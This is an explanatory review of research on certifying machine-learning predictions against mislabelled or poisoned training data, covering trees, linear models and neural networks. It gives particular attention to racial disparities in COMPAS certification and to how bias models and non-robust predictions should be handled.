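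Suppose there are two training records with labels 3 and 4, and z = (−1, 2), so the prediction is −3 + 8 = 5. At most one label is wrong, by at most 1. An error in the first label moves the prediction by up to 1, and an error in the second moves it by up to 2, so the prediction's lowest possible value is 3 and its highest is 7. This proves robustness for a user who can tolerate a change of 3, but provides a counterexample for one who can tolerate only 1. No such shortcut exists for trees, because one changed label can alter a split and so change the effect of every other label.

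The method is also exact for yes-or-no decisions, where the labels are 0 and 1. With up to 1% of labels wrong, Meyer and colleagues found that 72.8% of COMPAS predictions were robust, and for the other 27.2% they could produce a relabelling that changed the outcome. The tree tool certified 3.0% at the same level and left most of the rest undecided. The difference doesn't show that linear models are more robust than trees, since the two papers also divided the data differently.

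The exact method took only 44.9 seconds to check 1,000 people from a newer income dataset. A faster version, which computes a range for each weight in advance, took 6.3 seconds, but like the tree tool, it can fail to certify predictions that are robust. Robustness depends heavily on the size of the errors. When the task was to predict a salary to within $2,000, 97.1% of predictions were robust if up to 10% of the recorded salaries could be off by as much as $1,000. Only 3.6% were robust if up to 2% of the salaries could be off by as much as $10,000. The method covers wrong labels but not missing or fake records, and it requires models trained with the formula above rather than the gradual training methods common in practice.

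### A better search for counterexamples in trees

In *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) take the role of an attacker who can flip a limited number of labels and wants the model to make as many mistakes as possible. A simple greedy attack tries flipping each label in turn, trains a new tree each time, keeps the flip that lowers accuracy most, and repeats the process. With 5,000 records and 500 flips, it may have to train 2.5 million trees.

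Their attack, Timber, avoids most of this work. Flipping a single label rarely changes the split at the top of a tree, which is chosen using all the records, but it may well change a split further down. At every node, Timber marks the records whose labels could flip without changing the best split there. To test a flip, it follows the record down the tree to the first node where the split might change, and retrains only from that node downwards. It makes the same flips as the simple attack, usually in less time. On Spambase, a dataset of emails, flipping 10% of the labels took 3 hours 7 minutes instead of 6 hours 55 minutes. Calzavara and colleagues ran these tests on random forests, which combine the votes of several trees, and allowed depths of up to 25. They also tried random flips, but left them out of the comparison because the results were so poor.

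Timber can show that a single prediction isn't robust, but only by luck, because its search aims to lower overall accuracy. Calzavara and colleagues leave attacks on specific predictions to future work. The search can also miss counterexamples, because it greedily chooses one flip at a time and may overlook flips that do harm only in combination. The retraining shortcut should suit a search aimed at one person, since changes to parts of the tree that the person never reaches can't affect that person's prediction. Kim, Mitchell and Wang's 2026 search targets single predictions, but it works on neural networks.

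### Certificates for neural networks

Exact certificates against wrong labels now exist for some neural networks. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, rely on a known result about very wide networks. As the layers become infinitely wide, a network trained in a certain way behaves like a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier. Its decision depends on whether this sum is positive or negative:

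α₁y₁Q₁ + α₂y₂Q₂ + … + αₙyₙQₙ

Each label yᵢ is 1 or −1, Qᵢ measures how similar training record i is to the new case, and αᵢ is the weight that training gives to the record. The sum resembles the one for linear regression, except that the weights αᵢ depend on the labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore combine the conditions for training and the permitted label changes in one large optimisation problem. Its solution shows whether the prediction can change. The time to solve it can grow exponentially with the number of labelled records, and their experiments used only 10 or 20 labelled records per class.

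Sabanayagam and colleagues also computed how many predictions a single relabelling could change at once, which Meyer and colleagues did not. Pointwise certification tests each person's prediction against the dataset that is worst for that person. That dataset may differ from person to person, but at most one of the alternatives can be the true, unbiased dataset. In one test, with up to 20% of the labels wrong, they could not certify any prediction individually, yet no single relabelling could change more than 60% of them. So even if every undecided COMPAS prediction were not robust, correcting the data would not necessarily change them all.

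Mohgaonkar and colleagues made exact certification fast enough for much larger datasets. They capped the weights αᵢ so low that every weight reaches the cap regardless of the labels. The weights are then all equal, and the prediction is again a fixed weighted sum of the labels. For two classes, the worst case comes from flipping the most influential labels first, much as in linear regression. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they could still certify some correct predictions with up to 1,000 wrong labels, or 2% of the training data. The low cap can reduce accuracy, but they found that accuracy remained competitive. Like the 2024 method, theirs is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and it becomes more reliable for real networks as their width grows.

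*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, by Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), is the closest parallel to the tree method. Their method tracks a range for every parameter of an ordinary, finite network and widens it at each training step to allow for the worst change in the data. It covers altered features and labels, and also added or removed records if the training procedure limits the influence of each one. It is sound but incomplete, and it loses precision much as Antidote-P does. At each step it picks the most damaging records separately for every parameter, although the same records are unlikely to be the worst for all of them. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the resulting guarantees can become vacuous after just a few training steps, especially when there are more than two classes.

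## Differences between demographic groups and what a certificate means

The COMPAS records come from a tool that US courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Critics contest such predictions partly because the labels record re-arrests. Singh and Castillo point out in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) that an arrest is not a conviction and that arrest rates often differ between demographic groups.

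Meyer and colleagues broke their results down by race and gender. With up to 0.4% of the labels wrong, or 18 of 4,629, the tool certified the predictions for half the White women in the test set and for none of the Black people. They also reported how often a random search found a way to change the prediction by relabelling up to 3% of the training data.

| Group | Certified at 0.4% | Counterexample found at 3% |
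|---|---|---|
| White women | 50.4% | 29% |
| White men | 38.8% | 27% |
| Black men | 0% | 37% |
| Black women | 0% | 50% |

To explain the gap, they looked for the best split within each group separately. Every group had the same best split, but its normalised impurity was 0.41 for White women and 0.46 for Black people, so it is less accurate at separating Black defendants who reoffended from those who did not. The tool never calculates this difference in the data, because the learner builds one tree from everyone's records and the tool's intervals describe that whole training set.

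Meyer and colleagues used the random search to check whether the gap came from the tool's loose bounds. Loose bounds can't produce a counterexample, and the search found counterexamples more often for Black people. But the sample was only 100 people, and they don't report how many belonged to each group. If ten were Black women, 50% would be five people, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 81%. Pooling women and men helps only a little. Suppose the sample had 50 Black and 50 White people, with counterexamples for 19 and 13 of them respectively, which matches the total of 32. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in nearly one sample in four. Meyer and colleagues saw the same tendency under other bias models, but that adds little evidence if they tested the same 100 people. The check therefore only weakly supports their view that the gap lies in the data.

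### How race can enter the verdict

The inference rule suggests a more specific explanation. In a stump, certification depends only on which side of each surviving split a person falls on, and the tool finds those splits from the training data alone. Two people who fall on the same side of every surviving split therefore get the same result. Race itself affects the result only if one of those splits is on race.

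Without a split on race, a gap in certification rates between racial groups can only come from differences in their other features. Suppose the only surviving split is on the number of previous offences, and the majority label is secure only among people with few. If 50% of White women and 30% of Black men have few previous offences, then 50% of White women and 30% of Black men are certified.

A rate of zero is unlikely to arise this way, because more than a third of the White defendants would have to share a combination of features that no Black defendant in the test set had. More likely, a split on race, or on a near-perfect proxy for it, had survived at 0.4%. This is an inference, since Meyer and colleagues don't list the surviving splits.

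In the example of the nine job applicants, suppose again that the employer wrongly rejected at most one Black applicant. The cost of splitting on race then lies in the interval [3.43, 5.43]. Because 3.43 is below the lowest upper bound, 4, the tool must keep the split. Both Black applicants in the data were rejected, but one of those rejections may be wrong, so a tie is possible and the label for a new Black applicant is undecided. This split alone prevents the tool from giving a certificate to any Black applicant, even one with a score of 9.

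A race split can also prevent certification without a near-tie, if another surviving split gives a different prediction. Four of the seven applicants who aren't Black were accepted, and none of their labels can change, so the race split predicts "accept" for any new applicant who isn't Black. But if that person scored 3 or less, the split "score ≤ 3" predicts "reject", so the tool can't certify the prediction. In COMPAS, a Black defendant would likewise lose the certificate if a race split predicted "will reoffend" and any other surviving split predicted "will not".

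### Two descriptions of one injustice

Meyer and colleagues then tried two targeted bias models that describe unequal policing. In the first, some Black people have a positive label, meaning that they reoffended, only because the police and courts treated them more harshly. In the second, some White people have a negative label only because the police and courts were lenient.

Under the first model, about half of every group gets a certificate at 0.4% bias. From 1.1% to at least 10.8%, the tool certifies 32.9% of White people and no Black people. Under the second model the gap nearly vanishes, and Black men, who had no certificates under plain FLIP at 0.4%, have the highest rate of any group. The two models differ only in which group's records are treated as wrong, and Meyer and colleagues conclude that the choice of condition is crucial. They don't know whether the gap at higher bias levels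 under the first model comes from the data or from the tool's loose bounds, and they call for tests on other splits of the data into training and test sets.

A surviving race split would fit both patterns. The first model only allows positive labels to become negative, and only for Black people. White people whom every surviving split labels "will not reoffend" keep their certificates at any level of bias, because the permitted changes can only enlarge the negative majorities. That would explain why the rate for white people stays at 32.9%. Black people would lose their certificates once the limit is high enough to overturn a positive majority among Black defendants. At 1.1% the limit is 50 labels, and changing that many would erase a positive majority of 100.

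The second model can only add positive labels, and only for White people, so predictions of "will reoffend" are the most secure under it. If this explanation is right, the high rate for Black men does not benefit them, because it means that many of them get an unfavourable prediction that no permitted correction of the data could change.

The gaps on Adult Income are much smaller. Under FLIP, the rate for Black men is about five percentage points below that of the other groups. At higher levels of bias, White women are also about five points below White men and Black women. Limiting the errors to women with a negative label gives similar results. On Drug Consumption, men and women have comparable rates, and Meyer and colleagues did not compare racial groups because over 91% of the people in that dataset are White.

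### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate is only as reliable as the bias model it assumes. Meyer and colleagues say they don't address how a user could know that a bias model is right, or whether their language can express every real bias. If the police have mislabelled 10% of a group, a proof that covers 0.4% of the dataset may not apply to the dataset with the true labels.

Researchers can sometimes correct the labels instead. Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a risk-assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. A return to prison there doesn't always mean a new offence, since some people go back for a crime they committed before their first sentence. Singh and Castillo worked with researchers from the Catalan justice department to turn the legal definition of reoffending into an algorithm, and revised it until its labels matched those the researchers assigned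 by hand. They then used it to label about 17,500 releases. This removes one source of error, but it can't correct for unequal policing or sentencing, which affects who gets convicted.

A certified prediction can also be wrong, because the tool proves only that training on any dataset in the bias set would give the same label. The COMPAS stump's predictions match the recorded label for only 64% of defendants, and the recorded label may itself be wrong.

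The tool also cannot determine whether a task is a proper use of machine learning. Meyer and colleagues warn that people often use machine learning to legitimise harmful practices, and they do not intend their experiments on COMPAS as an endorsement of predicting who will reoffend. They chose the dataset because it shows how far certification rates can differ between groups and how sensitive those rates are to the bias model.

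### Who decides which datasets are plausible

In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023), Meyer and colleagues argue that no bias model is neutral, because deciding which alternative datasets are plausible is a normative judgement. They recommend making that judgement with experts on the data and on the society it describes. For example, a company might set salaries with a model trained on its current staff. If the company believes that it underpays women, the plausible datasets raise women's salaries by up to $10,000. If it believes that it overpays men, the plausible datasets lower men's salaries instead. Both beliefs describe the same pay gap, but they can lead to different conclusions about whose predictions are robust.

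They used their exact method to test the idea on linear classifiers. The classifiers predicted whether a person in Wisconsin earned over $50,000, whether a lender approved a mortgage, and whether a handwritten digit was a one or a seven.

| Task | Accuracy | Robust at 0.1% wrong labels | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 76.5% | 91.1% | 67.8% | 50.7% | 23.3% |
| Mortgages | 61.9% | 93.9% | 79.4% | 61.3% | 33.7% |
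| Digits | 98.9% | 98.3% | 93.1% | 84.4% | 60.8% |

The remaining predictions could all change. With 1% of the labels wrong, they make up 49.3% of the income predictions and 38.7% of the mortgage predictions. Meyer and colleagues doubt that anyone should use linear classifiers on such data unless they are very confident in the labels.

Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni also compared two ways of describing discrimination. One "promotes" the disadvantaged group by changing some of its negative labels to positive, and the other "demotes" the advantaged group by changing some of its positive labels to negative. When up to 12% of all income labels could be wrong, and they could be anyone's, no prediction was robust. Over 95% of predictions were robust when only Black people's labels could be changed from negative to positive, and over 60% were robust when only White people's labels could be changed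 from positive to negative.

The first figure is less reassuring than it looks because fewer than 2% of the records describe Black people, which means that far fewer than 12% of the labels could change. When a group is scarce in the data, this kind of bias model allows few changes. The scarcity may itself be a bias, which should be modeled with MISS instead.

The effects on different groups in income data from five US states resemble those in COMPAS. Restricting the possible errors to one group's records increased robustness more for the other group. Allowing only changes that promote Black people, for instance, made predictions much more robust for White people but only modestly more robust for Black people.

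The group with the higher robustness rate varies by state. Meyer and colleagues found that, with no restriction on the errors, Black people had higher rates in Georgia and Louisiana, where they make up nearly a quarter of the data. White people had much higher rates in Oregon, where only 1.4% of the records describe Black people. Men had higher rates than women in every state but Wisconsin, sometimes by more than 20 points. Meyer and colleagues call these experiments "toy phenomena" because they aren't social scientists and reduced race and gender to two categories each.

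### What to do when a prediction is not robust

The 2023 paper offers several options for handling cases where a person's prediction could change. The system can abstain and pass the case to a human or another model, or give the person the most favourable outcome that any plausible dataset supports. The second option does not work when loans or jobs are limited. Meyer and colleagues suggest that it might then be appropriate to choose at random among the possible models, so that organisations training on the same flawed data do not all reject the same people. If robustness is low overall or for one group, they advise using a different algorithm, improving the data or not using machine learning at all. Stronger regularisation, a setting that keeps a linear model's weights small, also makes predictions more robust but somewhat less accurate.

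In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, which Albarghouthi and D'Antoni co-wrote, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) surveyed 358 adults in the United States. Participants read about a decision system, then learned that a second model agreed with human experts as often as the first did but disagreed with the first about some people. They chose between pairs of ways to settle the disagreements. Leaving the decision to a human expert won 79.5% of its pairings, while choosing at random won 27.9%. Participants also disliked the usual practice of picking one model and ignoring the other.

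Yet learning about the disagreement did not lower participants' overall rating of the system's fairness. On a seven-point scale, ratings of the outcomes fell by about 0.12 points, while ratings of how appropriate it was to use the system rose by about 0.13. The scenarios ranged from tumour detection to airline upgrades and did not include criminal justice. No participant learned that their own result depended on the choice of model, and Meyer and colleagues expect that learning this would lower the ratings.

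Human review is the popular choice, but at the rates above, people would have to review half of the income cases. Review also helps only if the reviewers don't simply follow the score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. They trained one model on one year of past applications and another on two years. The models were about equally accurate, but they put 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, alongside the full application.

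Among applicants whose scores differed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error allows an increase of about one point, which is not trivial when only about 4% of these applicants got in. Officers who ignore an arbitrary score may also be biased themselves. Lee and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable White ones.

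Singh and Castillo argue for the most favourable outcome when the decision is a punishment. They built 78 models of reoffending with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups, and found that the models disagreed about roughly 30% of the people released in 2019. They propose giving each person the lowest risk score from any of the models, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with a single model of the same type trained for accuracy, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%.
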